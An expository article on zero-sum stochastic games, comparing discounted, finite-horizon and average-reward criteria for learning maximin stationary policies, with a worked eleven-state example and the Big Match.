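# How many samples it takes to learn a maximin stationary policy in a zero-sum stochastic game, with discounted and with average reward

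## Zero-sum stochastic games and what has to be learned

In a zero-sum stochastic game, two players move among a finite set of states over many steps. In each state, both players choose actions simultaneously. Their actions together determine a payment from Player 2 to Player 1 and the probabilities of the next state. An action therefore affects both the current payment and, through the next state, later payments. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how to act well based on observed rewards, usually call it a Markov game.

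In Shapley's model, the players know the transition probabilities. Suppose instead that Player 1 knows the states, actions and payoffs, but can learn about the transition probabilities only by observing transitions. With enough observations, Player 1 can work out a policy that does almost as well as possible against a worst-case opponent. The number needed depends on the size of the game, the desired accuracy and, more than one might expect, how rewards are combined over time.

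### The game and its policies

Let S be the number of states, A the number of Player 1's actions and B the number of Player 2's. If a state has fewer actions than others, duplicates of its actions make up the difference. Each state then has AB joint actions, so the game has SAB triples of a state and a joint action. Each triple (s, a, b) has a reward r(s, a, b) between 0 and 1, which Player 2 pays to Player 1, and a probability p(s′ | s, a, b) for each possible next state s′. Notation varies between papers. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017), for example, uses A in its bounds for the number of joint actions, which is AB here.

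In the order of play given in Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools*, both players know the current state and choose their actions, both choices become public, and the new state follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, including the opponent's past actions and the number of steps played. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so it can be written as a fixed table that gives the probability of each action in each state. Such a table cannot hold a general history-dependent policy, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of play, and this is the practical reason for wanting a stationary policy.

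When Player 1's stationary policy is fixed, Player 2 faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the one-player version of the game, with Player 1's randomness built into the transitions and rewards. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves that in a finite MDP some pure stationary policy, with one fixed action per state, does as well as any other policy, under both discounted and average rewards. Player 2 therefore always has a pure stationary best response, meaning a policy that does the most damage to Player 1. There are at most B to the power S pure stationary policies, and standard MDP methods find the best one without checking them all.

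Player 1's worst-case payoff under a policy is the payoff when player 2 plays a best response to it. A maximin policy maximizes this worst-case payoff, and an ε-maximin policy comes within ε of the maximum.

### Why a maximin policy usually randomises

Take a game with a single state, so that only the payment matters. Player 1 picks a row, Player 2 a column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
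| Row 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If Player 1 always plays row 1, Player 2 answers with column 2 and pays 0.3. Always playing row 2 also guarantees only 0.3. If Player 1 instead plays row 1 with probability p, the expected payment is 0.3 + 0.6p against column 1 and 0.9 − 0.6p against column 2. The guarantee is the smaller of the two. It is largest at p = ½, where both equal 0.6, twice what a fixed row guarantees.

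Player 2 can keep Player 1's average payoff to 0.6, whichever row Player 1 chooses, by tossing a coin between the columns. The most Player 1 can guarantee therefore equals the lowest limit Player 2 can enforce, and this common number is the value of the matrix game, written val. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite matrix game has a value if both players may randomise. Without randomising, Player 1 can guarantee only 0.3 in this game, and the lowest limit Player 2 can enforce is 0.9.

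If Player 1 uses a slightly biased coin with p = 0.6, Player 2's best response is column 2, the payment drops to 0.54, and the policy is 0.06-maximin. A learner working from limited data makes this kind of error.

Some games don't require players to randomize. In a turn-based game such as Go, only one player has a real choice in each state, so every matrix has a single row or a single column, and a fixed (pure) choice is as good as any mixture. MDPs are the extreme case. But Neyman points out that the existence of pure optimal policies in MDPs does not carry over to zero-sum games in general, and the table above is a counterexample.

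### Three ways of adding up the rewards

When a game has more than one state, the reward at a single step is not enough to judge how well a player has done, so the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … must be combined into one result. Three conventions for doing this are common. E denotes the expected value over the players' random choices and the game's randomness.

| Criterion | Player 1's result from a given start | Range |
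|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon of T steps | E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] | 0 to T |
| Discounted, with factor γ below 1 | E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] | 0 to 1/(1−γ) |
| Average reward, or gain | limit of E[r₁ + … + r_T]/T as T grows | 0 to 1 |

In the discounted sum, a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The average reward does not depend on any finite stretch of play. For stationary policies, the limit of the running average always exists. But a player with memory can alternate ever longer spells of high and low reward so that the running average never converges, so definitions that cover all policies use a lower limit. *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2019) takes the lower limit of the running average along each play and then its expectation.

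For each criterion, the value of the game from a state is the highest payoff that Player 1 can guarantee from there, which is also the lowest payoff to which Player 2 can limit Player 1. In the average-reward game, the players may only be able to get arbitrarily close to this value. A policy that is maximin under one criterion can be poor under another.

The ranges in the table matter when comparing accuracies. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) uses the plain discounted sum, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ). Sorin and Neyman multiply the sum by 1−γ, which puts it on the scale of a single reward. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the plain sum is an error of 0.001 in the rescaled one, so a sample bound for the plain sum may be larger only because the same numerical error represents a hundred times more accuracy.

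The finite-horizon game is the easiest to solve when the transition probabilities are known. One works backwards from the end. With one step left, each state is a matrix game with entries r(s, a, b). With k steps left, the entries are the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state with k−1 steps left. The resulting policy is generally not stationary, because it depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state. For example, an investment that takes ten steps to pay off is worthless with five steps left.

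### Shapley's operator and the discounted game

In the discounted game the future looks the same at every step, which suggests looking for one list of state values that reproduces itself. Start from any guess V(s) of what each state is worth. The guess turns every state into an ordinary matrix game, where the entry for row a and column b is

r(s, a, b) + γ · (the average of V(s′) over next states s′, weighted by p(s′ | s, a, b)).

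Solving these S matrix games gives a new list of values. The Shapley operator is the map from the old list to the new one, in short

V → val{r + γPV},

where PV stands for the expected value of V at the next state.

The operator is useful because it brings any two guesses closer together. The proof uses a fact about single matrices. If no entry of M differs from the matching entry of N by more than d, then val M and val N differ by at most d. Federgruen (1980) gives a short proof of this fact in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*. If Player 1 uses the mixture that is optimal in M and Player 2 uses the mixture that is optimal in N, the expected payment is at least val M when computed from M and at most val N when computed from N. So val M − val N is no larger than the expected difference of the entries, which is at most d. Exchanging M and N gives the same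 bound for val N − val M.

If two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state, the matrices built from them have the same rewards and probabilities, so their entries differ by at most γd, and therefore so do the new values. Each application of the operator thus multiplies the largest gap by at most γ. This makes the operator a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point V\*, and applying it repeatedly converges to V\* from any starting guess. From an all-zero guess, the error after k rounds is at most γ^k/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, it takes 917 rounds to push that bound below 0.01.

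We still have to show that V\* is the value of the game. Suppose Player 1 computes an optimal mixture for each state's matrix game at V\* and uses it on every visit to that state. Then at every step, whatever Player 2 does, even using the full history, the expected reward plus γ times the expected V\* of the next state is at least the V\* of the current state. Summing these inequalities with weights 1, γ, γ², … cancels the intermediate V\* terms. After n steps, Player 1's expected discounted reward is therefore at least V\* of the starting state minus a remainder of size at most γⁿ/(1−γ), which vanishes as n grows. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that Player 2 can hold Player 1's expected discounted reward to at most V\*. So V\* is the value from every starting state, and each player has a stationary policy that attains it from all of them.

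This is a modern form of Shapley's 1953 theorem, which had no discount factor. As *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) presents the original, every joint action in every state ends the game with positive probability. If the smallest such probability is q and no payment exceeds M, the expected total is at most M/q, and the operator contracts by the factor 1−q. Discounting by γ is equivalent to continuing after each step with probability γ and stopping with probability 1−γ.

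### Average reward: bias, span and diameter

When γ reaches 1 the contraction is gone. The map h → val{r + Ph} still never pushes two guesses further apart, but it need not bring them closer either, and adding a constant to h merely adds the same constant to the output. With no discount the total of the rewards usually grows without bound, so a fixed point is too much to hope for. What one can hope for is a list h that the operator raises by the same amount ρ in every state:

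val{r + Ph} = ρ + h.

This is the average-reward optimality equation. Suppose it has a solution, and let Player 1 play the optimal mixture in each state's matrix game, built with h. By the same cancelling argument, now without weights, the expected total reward over T steps is at least Tρ plus h of the starting state minus the expected h of the final state. Dividing by T shows that Player 1's long-run average reward is at least ρ against any opponent. Player 2 can also keep that average from exceeding ρ, so ρ is the average value of the game. Federgruen also records that, when the average value is the same from every state, the equation has a solution if and only if the two players have stationary policies that are best responses to each other. Some games have no such policies, so their equations have no solution.

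The number h(s) is the bias of state s. For a fixed pair of stationary policies, it is the expected sum, over all future steps, of the reward minus ρ. It measures the advantage in total reward from starting in s, which lasts however long the game runs but does not affect the long-run average. Adding a constant to h leaves the equation satisfied, so only differences in bias matter. The span H, the largest bias minus the smallest, summarizes these differences. (H always means the span here; a finite horizon is T.) By the inequality above, a maximin policy derived from h earns an expected total reward of at least Tρ − H over T steps, for every T. H is the total reward lost by being in the worst state instead of the best, and Wei and colleagues give this as the reason games with a large span are hard to learn, since each visit to a bad state loses a lot of reward.

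The diameter D is related to the span but easier to picture. It bounds the expected number of steps from any state to any other. With one player, this assumes the player takes the quickest route, but with two, the definition has to specify who is trying to get there. Wei and colleagues use two versions. The strict one requires play to get from any state to any other within D expected steps under every pair of stationary policies, even when neither player is trying to get there. The milder one requires only that, whatever stationary policy Player 2 adopts, Player 1 has a stationary policy that makes the trip within D expected steps, so Player 2 cannot lock Player 1 into a bad state.

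The milder condition is enough for the optimality equation to have a solution with a span of at most D. Intuitively, Player 1 can get from a bad state to a better one in D steps on average, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 in reward per step on the way. The loss can be much smaller, so D may greatly overstate the span.

### The eleven-state game

The following example illustrates these quantities and can be solved by hand. It has a start state, nine road states in a row and a good state.

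| State | Player 1's action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stay | 0.3 | Start |
| Start | Set out | 0 | Road 1 |
| Road 1 to road 8 | None to choose | 0 | The next road state |
| Road 9 | None to choose | 0 | Good |
| Good | Row 1 | 0.9 or 0.3, by Player 2's column | Good |
| Good | Row 2 | 0.3 or 0.9, by Player 2's column | Good |
| Good | Row 3 | 1 | Start |

Player 2's actions affect only the reward in the good state, and Player 1 alone controls the transitions between states. If we duplicate existing actions where needed so that Player 1 has three actions and Player 2 has two in each of the 11 states, the game has 11 · 3 · 2 = 66 triples of a state and one action for each player.

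In the good state, the first two rows form the matrix game above, with value 0.6. Row 3 gives a higher immediate reward than either but returns Player 1 to the start. A natural policy for Player 1 is to go to the good state, then toss a coin between rows 1 and 2 forever and never play row 3. This gives an average of 0.6 from every starting state, since reaching the good state takes finite time and doesn't affect the long-run average.

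The guess satisfies the optimality equation. With ρ = 0.6 and bias 0 in the good state, we can work backwards along the road. Road 9 has reward 0 and leads to the good state, so its bias h satisfies 0 + 0 = 0.6 + h, which gives h = −0.6. The bias falls by 0.6 with each road state further back, so road 1 has bias −5.4. At the start, Player 1 can set out, which is worth 0 − 5.4 = −5.4, or stay, which is worth 0.3 plus the bias of the start. If setting out is better, the start has bias −5.4 − 0.6 = −6. Staying is worth 0.3 − 6 = −5.7, which is indeed less than −5.4. In the good state, row 3 is worth 1 − 6 = −5 against either column, far below the 0.6 that Player 1 can guarantee with the coin toss. The matrix game there therefore has value 0.6, which equals ρ plus the good state's bias of 0.

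The average value is therefore 0.6, the bias runs from −6 at the start to 0 in the good state, and the span H is 6. A player who begins at the start collects nothing for ten steps, so they fall 6 behind the average of 0.6 a step and never make up the difference.

Player 1 can drive the game round a loop of eleven states, from the start along the road to the good state and back by row 3. Player 1 can therefore get from any state to any other in at most 10 steps, whatever Player 2 does. In the milder sense, the diameter is 10, which is larger than the span of 6 because Player 1 gives up only 0.6 per step of the walk. In the strict sense, the diameter is infinite, because Player 1 could stay at the start forever and never reach the other ten states.

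Player 1 has six pure stationary policies in this game, since there are two choices at the start and three in the good state. None of them guarantees more than 0.3. The worst is to set out and then always take row 3, which earns a single reward of 1 every eleven steps, an average of about 0.09.

### What counts as having learned, and where the data come from

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, a statistical error below a chosen threshold. For a maximin policy, the samples are observed transitions, and the error is the gap between the value of the game and the learned policy's worst-case payoff. The learner chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and seeks a policy that is ε-maximin with probability at least 1−δ. Most results in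 the field are upper bounds, which give a number of transitions that suffices for a particular algorithm. A lower bound is a number of transitions below which every algorithm fails on some game of the given size.

The worst case in this definition is an opponent's best response in the true game. A policy that appears safe in the learner's estimated game, or that did well against the opponent it faced, may still do badly against that response.

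Some papers have a different target. Zhang and colleagues look for an ε-Nash pair, two policies such that neither player can gain more than ε by changing their own. Player 1's policy in such a pair is 2ε-maximin. The pair yields Player 1 at most ε less than the value, because otherwise Player 1 could gain more than ε by switching to a maximin policy, and Player 2 can lower that result by at most ε by changing policy. Wei and colleagues count the steps at which the stationary policy in use is more than ε short of maximin. If that count is at most L, a run longer than L steps must have used an ε-maximin policy at some point, though one still needs a way to tell which policy it was.

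The number of transitions needed also depends on who chooses which ones the learner sees. The most favorable setting for the learner is a simulator, or generative model, which returns a random next state for any triple (s, a, b), as often as requested. Zhang and colleagues query every triple N times, for N·S·A·B transitions in all, and estimate each transition probability as the fraction of the triple's queries that returned that next state. They then solve the estimated game as if it were the true one, which is called the plug-in method. They assume the rewards are known, because estimating them would add only a lower-order term to the number of samples. The eleven-state game requires 66N transitions, and its good state is no harder to sample than the start.

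Without a simulator, samples have to come from playing the game. If the learner controls both players, it can make Player 2 choose any column, but it needs ten steps each time to get from the start to the good state. Wei and colleagues call learning with control of both players the offline setting, whereas Chen and colleagues, like most recent authors, use "offline" for learning from a fixed record of past play with no further access to the game.

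The hardest setting is the one Wei and colleagues call online, where the learner does not control the opponent. Player 2 then partly determines what Player 1 sees, and success is usually measured by regret, the sum over all steps of ρ minus the reward received. A learner can have low regret without having learned a good maximin policy. If Player 2 plays column 1 on every visit to the good state, a Player 1 who settles on row 1 earns 0.9 a step. This is above the value of 0.6, so the regret becomes negative, even though Player 1's policy guarantees only 0.3.

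## Choosing between a finite horizon, discounting and average reward

Most theoretical results on reinforcement learning concern the finite-horizon or the discounted criterion, as *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) observes. Both are easier to analyze than the average reward. But the criterion determines which policy counts as maximin, so a learner who picks an unsuitable criterion can end up with an excellent policy for the wrong problem, however many transitions they observe. Wei and colleagues write that discounting might not suit stochastic games that require long-term planning, because only finitely many steps matter in the discounted sum.

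### The objection to discounting

Wei and colleagues credit the point to two earlier papers, but those papers object to different things. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that only a finite number of steps is relevant under discounting, so a discounted problem resembles a series of trials of constant length. Every step has some weight, but the weights shrink so fast that later steps hardly count. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight and the first 44 carry 99%, so whatever happens after step 44 can change the discounted return by at most 1% of its range.

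Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, object instead that under discounting a learner can never make up for a bad start, because every learner plays badly at first and the early steps count the most. At γ = 0.99, a learner who earns nothing for 100 steps has lost 63% of the largest possible total. Under average reward, the same 100 steps don't change the long-run average. This objection matters only if the reward collected during learning counts. It doesn't count for someone who queries a simulator and hands over a policy at the end, so the objection of Jaksch and colleagues is the relevant one for the number of samples needed to find a good policy.

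The eleven-state game is a good test of it. Player 1 can stay at the start for 0.3 a step, or set out, earn nothing for ten steps and then get 0.6 a step from the coin toss in the good state. The discounted totals are

staying: 0.3/(1−γ)  setting out: γ^10 · 0.6/(1−γ).

Setting out is better only if γ^10 > 0.5, which means γ above about 0.933. At γ = 0.9, staying has a discounted value of 3 and setting out has 2.09, so the optimal discounted policy keeps Player 1 at the start forever. Player 1 then collects 0.3 a step, half of what the average-reward policy guarantees. More data would not help, because Player 1 would make the same choice even knowing every transition probability exactly.

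If the discount factor γ is lower still, below 4/7, Player 1 also makes the wrong choice in the good state. Row 3 gives a reward of 1 at once and leads back to the start, where Player 1 then stays, for a total of 1 + 0.3γ/(1−γ). This is more than the coin toss's total of 0.6/(1−γ), so a player who began in the good state would leave it immediately.

No single discount factor is safe for every game. At γ = 0.99, Player 1 would accept a walk of 68 steps without reward but refuse one of 69. A walk of 1,000 steps would need γ above 0.9993. The threshold also depends on how finely the modeler divides time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that the discount factor belongs to the objective and is not the physical sampling interval. Suppose a modeler splits every step of the eleven-state game into two half-steps with half the reward, leaving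 the game itself unchanged, but keeps γ at 0.95. The walk now takes 20 steps instead of 10, so its discount multiplier falls from 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 to 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, and Player 1 switches from setting out to staying.

The same thing happens in much simpler problems. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give a one-player example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, and the goal at position 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the costs stop. Pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 a step forever. Without discounting, the total cost of pushing is infinite. With a discount factor of α it is only 1/(1−α), which is less than the discounted cost of the walk for any α below about 0.916, so the optimal plan never reaches the goal.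 Georgiev and colleagues also prove that whenever a planner can either reach a goal or go round in a loop, some choice of costs and discount factor makes the loop optimal.

The mistake doesn't show up in Strehl and Littman's measure of regret, which Jaksch and colleagues discuss. It compares the learner with an optimal discounted policy from the states the learner visits. At γ = 0, any policy that takes the best immediate reward has zero regret, even if it never moves to the states where the rewards are high. In the eleven-state game at γ = 0.9, a player who never leaves the start also has zero regret by this measure, although they lose 0.3 at every step relative to the average value of 0.6.

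The objection is correct for any fixed γ. It is weaker if γ can be chosen for each game, because a γ close enough to 1 makes Player 1 set out. Whoever chooses γ then has to know how close is enough and collect the extra samples.

### Two faults of a finite horizon

An alternative is to plan for T steps without discounting, then plan for another T steps from the current state. This can fail in two independent ways.

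The horizon may be too short for the investment to pay off. If Player 1 sets out from the start with at least 11 steps left, the first ten earn nothing. After that, each step in the good state is worth 0.6, except the last. With no future to protect, Player 1 does best to take row 3 on the last step and collect 1. The total is

0.6 · (T − 11) + 1 = 0.6T − 5.6,

against 0.3T for staying. At T = 18 these are 5.2 and 5.4, and at T = 19 they are 5.8 and 5.7. With any horizon below 19, the optimal plan from the start therefore never sets out, and a player who repeats it earns 0.3 a step forever. Starting in the good state doesn't help for long. On the last step of the first plan, Player 1 takes row 3, lands at the start, and stays there.

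A longer horizon fixes this short-sightedness but leaves the end-of-horizon effect. With T = 25, Player 1 sets out, tosses the coin 14 times and takes the payment of 1 on the last step, for a total of 9.4. This would be right if the game stopped there, since another coin toss would have brought only 0.6. But if play continues without a reset, Player 1 is back at the start and has to walk the whole road again. Repeating the plan earns 9.4 every 25 steps, or 0.376 a step.

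In the last step, row 3 brings 0.4 more than the coin toss but moves Player 1 from the good state to the start, where the bias is 6 lower. The net loss is 5.6 per round of T steps. For every T from 19 up, a player who repeats the T-step plan therefore earns 0.6 − 5.6/T per step, which approaches 0.6 as T grows but never reaches it.

| Criterion | Choice at the start | Choice in the good state | Long-run reward per step from the start |
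|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Stay | Coin toss | 0.3 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 | Set out | Coin toss | 0.6 |
| T = 18, repeated | Stay | Coin toss, then row 3 on the last step | 0.3 |
| T = 25, repeated | Set out | Coin toss, then row 3 on the last step | 0.376 |
| T = 100, repeated | Set out | Coin toss, then row 3 on the last step | 0.544 |
| Average reward | Set out | Coin toss | 0.6 |

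With discounting, a player at the start of this game loses half the reward if γ is below 0.933 and nothing if it is above. Lengthening the horizon, by contrast, reduces the loss gradually.

The T-step policy is also not stationary. In the good state, Player 1 needs to know whether this is the last step, and at the start, whether at least 19 steps remain. For T = 25, a full table has 275 entries, one for each combination of the 11 states and the number of remaining steps, while a stationary policy has 11.

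Player 1 can avoid the end-of-horizon effect by making a fresh T-step plan at every step and carrying out only its first decision, so that it never reaches the last step of a plan. With T = 19 or more, Player 1 then leaves the start, tosses the coin forever and earns the full 0.6. Replanning does not help if the horizon is too short, though. With T = 18, Player 1 still stays at the start.

A finite-horizon return can also include a final reward for the state in which the plan ends, as in the definition in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. If that final reward is the bias h, both faults disappear. Ending at the start then lowers the return by 6, so row 3 is no longer worth taking on the last step. By the average-reward optimality equation, working backwards from h adds ρ to every state's value at each step, and the same stationary policy is optimal however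 many steps remain, even with T = 1. But h depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and finding it requires solving the game.

### When the error is at most D/T

In the eleven-state game, the loss from a finite horizon shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Any game that meets the milder diameter condition has a similar guarantee, because the bias then has span at most D and the stationary maximin policy derived from it earns at least Tρ − D over T steps.

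A learner rarely has an exact solution, so Wei and colleagues prove a version for approximate ones. They apply an operator like Shapley's, without discounting, until the values of all states rise by nearly the same amount. This yields a list of state values v with span at most D and a stationary policy for Player 1. Whatever Player 2 does in state s, the policy satisfies

expected reward + expected v of the next state ≥ v(s) + ρ − τ,

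where τ is the tolerance at which they stop. As in the exact case, adding up these inequalities cancels the intermediate values of v. Even if Player 2 responds differently at each step, the policy's expected total over T steps is therefore at least

T(ρ − τ) − D.

Dividing by T shows that the policy's worst-case reward per step over the horizon is at least ρ − D/T − τ. Wei and colleagues apply the result to an estimated game, but the same argument holds for a known game.

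The bound also applies to a player who repeats an optimal T-step plan. From every state, such a plan guarantees at least as much over T steps as the stationary policy does. The long-run average is therefore at least ρ − D/T, even if each round starts in the worst state because the player moved there to collect the last reward of the previous round. In the eleven-state game, where D is 10, this lower bound is 0.2 for T = 25. Replacing D with the span, which is 6, raises it to 0.36, close to the actual average of 0.376. To come within 0.01 of the value, a player needs T = 1,000 according to the diameter bound and 600 according to the span bound, but 560 is actually enough.

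The algorithm of Wei and colleagues uses stationary policies. They divide the run into episodes only in the proof, to use existing results on finite-horizon learning. Longer episodes reduce the D/T error but let mistakes in the estimated transition probabilities add up for longer, so the proof uses an intermediate length.

Brafman and Tennenholtz tie the horizon to a policy instead of the diameter. They define a policy's ε-return mixing time as the number of steps after which its expected average reward stays within ε of its long-run guarantee, from any state and against any opponent. For Player 1's policy of setting out and then tossing the coin, the guaranteed average after t steps from the start is 0.6 − 6/t, so the mixing time is about 6/ε, or 120 steps for ε = 0.05. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that a learner shouldn't be expected to be faster than this, since even a player who knows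 the game needs this long to collect the reward. Their algorithm, R-MAX, therefore computes T-step plans instead of a stationary policy. Wei and colleagues compare this mixing time to D/ε, the horizon given by setting D/T equal to ε.

The diameter condition is essential. Suppose row 3 leads to a pit, with no exit and no reward, instead of back to the start. A T-step planner still takes the reward of 1 on the last step, because the plan ends before the pit can reduce its total. If play then continues, the planner earns nothing more, whether T was 25 or 25 million. The average value from the start is still 0.6, since Player 1 can avoid row 3. A discount factor of 0.95 works here, because the discounted total of the coin toss is 12 and entering the pit gives that up for a single reward of 1.

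### When a deadline or a discount is part of the problem

Often the true goal is the finite-horizon or discounted reward, and the average reward is an approximation to it, although the discussion so far has assumed the reverse.

If the game ends after T steps, the finite-horizon plan is the right choice, and the average-reward policy earns less. With 25 steps, the average-reward policy of setting out and tossing the coin to the end earns 9.0, compared with a possible 9.4. With 15 steps it earns 3.0, compared with 4.5 for staying at the start. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends a finite horizon for tasks with a known endpoint or a fixed duration, partly because it avoids discounting's bias toward early rewards.

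Interest is a good reason to discount. If a step takes a year and money earns interest at rate i, a payment one year ahead is worth γ = 1/(1+i) times the same payment today. In the eleven-state game, Player 1 earns nothing for ten years after setting out, then earns twice as much as before. Setting out is worthwhile only if money in the bank takes more than ten years to double, which means an interest rate below about 7.2%.

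A chance that the game ends after each step has the same effect as discounting, as in Shapley's original model. *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs* (2024) lists total payoff up to a random stopping time among the classic criteria for stochastic games. If the game stops with probability 10% after every step, Player 1 has a 35% chance of reaching the good state from the start. Staying at the start gives an expected total payoff of 3, and setting out gives 2.09, which are the discounted values at γ = 0.9. Staying is therefore the correct choice here, although it looked short-sighted before.

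Average reward suits systems that have no natural end. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* gives manufacturing, inventory control and queueing as examples, and *A Non-Asymptotic Theory of Seminorm Lyapunov Stability* (2025) recommends it where resets are impractical or artificial. Roch and Wang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, extend the case against discounting to games where the players are unsure of the transition probabilities. They warn that discounted and finite-horizon policies can be suboptimal in warehouse robotics, communication networks and financial markets. Georgiev and colleagues, who otherwise dislike discounting, think it might be fine for financial markets because these are so unpredictable. The field of application evidently doesn't settle the choice, since a trader who may go bankrupt next month and a fund that expects to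 trade for decades have different objectives in the same market.

In practice, people also tune the discount factor. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares effective horizons for one-player agents in small grid worlds. In a foraging task of up to 5,000 steps, horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best. In a four-room task with a distant jackpot, 128 steps worked best, and in a task with a single large reward at a goal, the best horizons were between 32 and 512 steps. The foraging task scatters 40 items over a 25-by-25 grid, so there is usually something worth collecting nearby, and the result therefore doesn't refute the planning objection. The scores, averaged over five runs, also reflect how easily a particular agent learns with each discount factor, which is separate from which policy is best.

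Average reward ignores any finite loss. Suppose Player 1 sets out with probability only 0.001 on each visit to the start of the eleven-state game. This stationary policy is exactly maximin under average reward, since Player 1 eventually reaches the good state and earns 0.6 a step from then on. But Player 1 first stays at the start 999 times on average, giving up about 300 in total reward.

Using an average criterion can cause more trouble in one-off tasks. Georgiev and colleagues turn a single trip to a goal into an endless task by sending the robot back to the start after each arrival and giving it a bonus. Minimizing the average cost per step then gives the original best route only if the bonus lies within a certain range. If the bonus is too small, the robot may do better to circle forever in a low-cost region. If it is too large, a shorter route with a higher total cost can become optimal,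 because the robot collects the bonus more often.

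## Checking that a stationary maximin policy exists

By Shapley's theorem, each player in a discounted game has an optimal stationary policy. With average reward, an optimal stationary policy may not exist, and the value of the game can be far above what any stationary policy guarantees. Anyone who plans to learn a stationary maximin policy should therefore first check that the game has one and that it guarantees a payoff close to the value.

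### The Big Match

The standard counterexample is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step Player 2 chooses Left or Right and Player 1 tries to guess the choice, earning 1 from Player 2 if correct and 0 if wrong. Play continues after a guess of Right ("Continue"). The first guess of Left ("Stop") ends the guessing, and Player 1 receives the payoff from that guess again at every later step.

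| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 now and forever | 0 now and forever |
| Continue | 0, then play again | 1, then play again |

The game has three states: the match itself, a won state with reward 1 at every step, and a lost state with reward 0 at every step. The last two are absorbing, meaning that play never leaves them.

The discounted game is easy to solve. Rescale the discounted sum by 1−γ and guess that the match is worth ½. Shapley's operator then gives a matrix game with entries 1 and 0 for Stop, and γ/2 and 1−γ/2 for Continue. If Player 1 stops with probability x, the expected result is

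against Left: x + (1−x)γ/2  against Right: (1−x)(1−γ/2).

The two are equal when x = (1−x)(1−γ), so

x = (1−γ)/(2−γ),

and both then equal ½. The guess reproduces itself, and since the operator has only one fixed point, the discounted value is ½ for every γ. The value per step is also ½ for every finite horizon, as Renault (2019) notes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*.

With an effective horizon of N = 1/(1−γ) steps, the formula becomes x = 1/(N+1). Player 1 stops with probability 1/11 at γ = 0.9, 1/101 at γ = 0.99 and 1/1001 at γ = 0.999, so a more patient player waits longer before taking the irreversible step.

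### Every stationary policy guarantees zero

Player 1's policy for γ = 0.99 can earn a long-run average reward of 0. If Player 2 always plays Right, Player 1 earns 1 per step until the first Stop, which comes after 100 rewards on average, and 0 forever after. Under the discounted criterion, the same play yields ½, because half of the discounted weight falls on the steps before the Stop.

The same response works against any stationary policy that stops with any positive probability, because Player 1 is then certain to stop eventually. The only other stationary policy never stops. If Player 2 always plays Left against it, the reward is 0 at every step. So every stationary policy of Player 1 guarantees exactly 0.

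Player 1's discounted policy looks much better when tested only in the discounted game, where it earns exactly ½ against every stationary opponent (*Playing against a stationary opponent*, 2025). Its average reward against the same opponent equals the probability that the opponent plays Left, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Letting the policy depend on the step number doesn't help either. Player 2 knows the policy, so they can find a step after which the chance of a first Stop is below any chosen ε. Player 2 plays Right up to that step and Left from then on. If Player 1 stops before the switch, they earn 0 forever. If they never stop, they earn 0 at every step after the switch. The only other case is a first Stop after the switch, which has probability below ε, so the average reward is below ε.

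Yet the average value of the match is ½. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to ½ by tossing a fair coin at every step, because Stop then wins or loses with equal probability and Continue earns ½ on average. This policy is stationary and optimal for Player 2, so only Player 1 lacks one.

For a learner, this is worse than the short-sightedness that a low discount factor causes in the eleven-state game, where any γ above 0.933 gave a policy that was also right for the average reward. In the Big Match, the discounted policy is worthless for the average reward at every γ, even though the discounted value is always correct.

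### Coming close to the value with memory

Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that Player 1 can guarantee almost ½ by reacting to Player 2's past choices. In the version that Renault proves, Player 1 fixes a whole number M and keeps a count m of how many more times Player 2 has played Right than Left. At each step Player 1 stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

With M = 9, Player 1 stops at the first stage with probability 1/100. Each Left by Player 2 raises this probability and each Right lowers it. Once Player 2 has played Left nine more times than Right, Player 1 stops for certain.

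If Player 2 always plays Left, Player 1 wins by the tenth step. If Player 2 always plays Right, the stopping probabilities shrink so quickly that Player 1 has only a 10% chance of ever stopping, and otherwise earns 1 a step forever. Switching from Right to Left defeated the policies based on the step number, but it fails here because Player 1 has at most a 10% chance of losing before the switch, and afterwards the Lefts push the count down until Player 1 stops and wins. Player 2 does best by mixing Left and Right. For example, alternating Right and Left holds the long-run average to 0.45.

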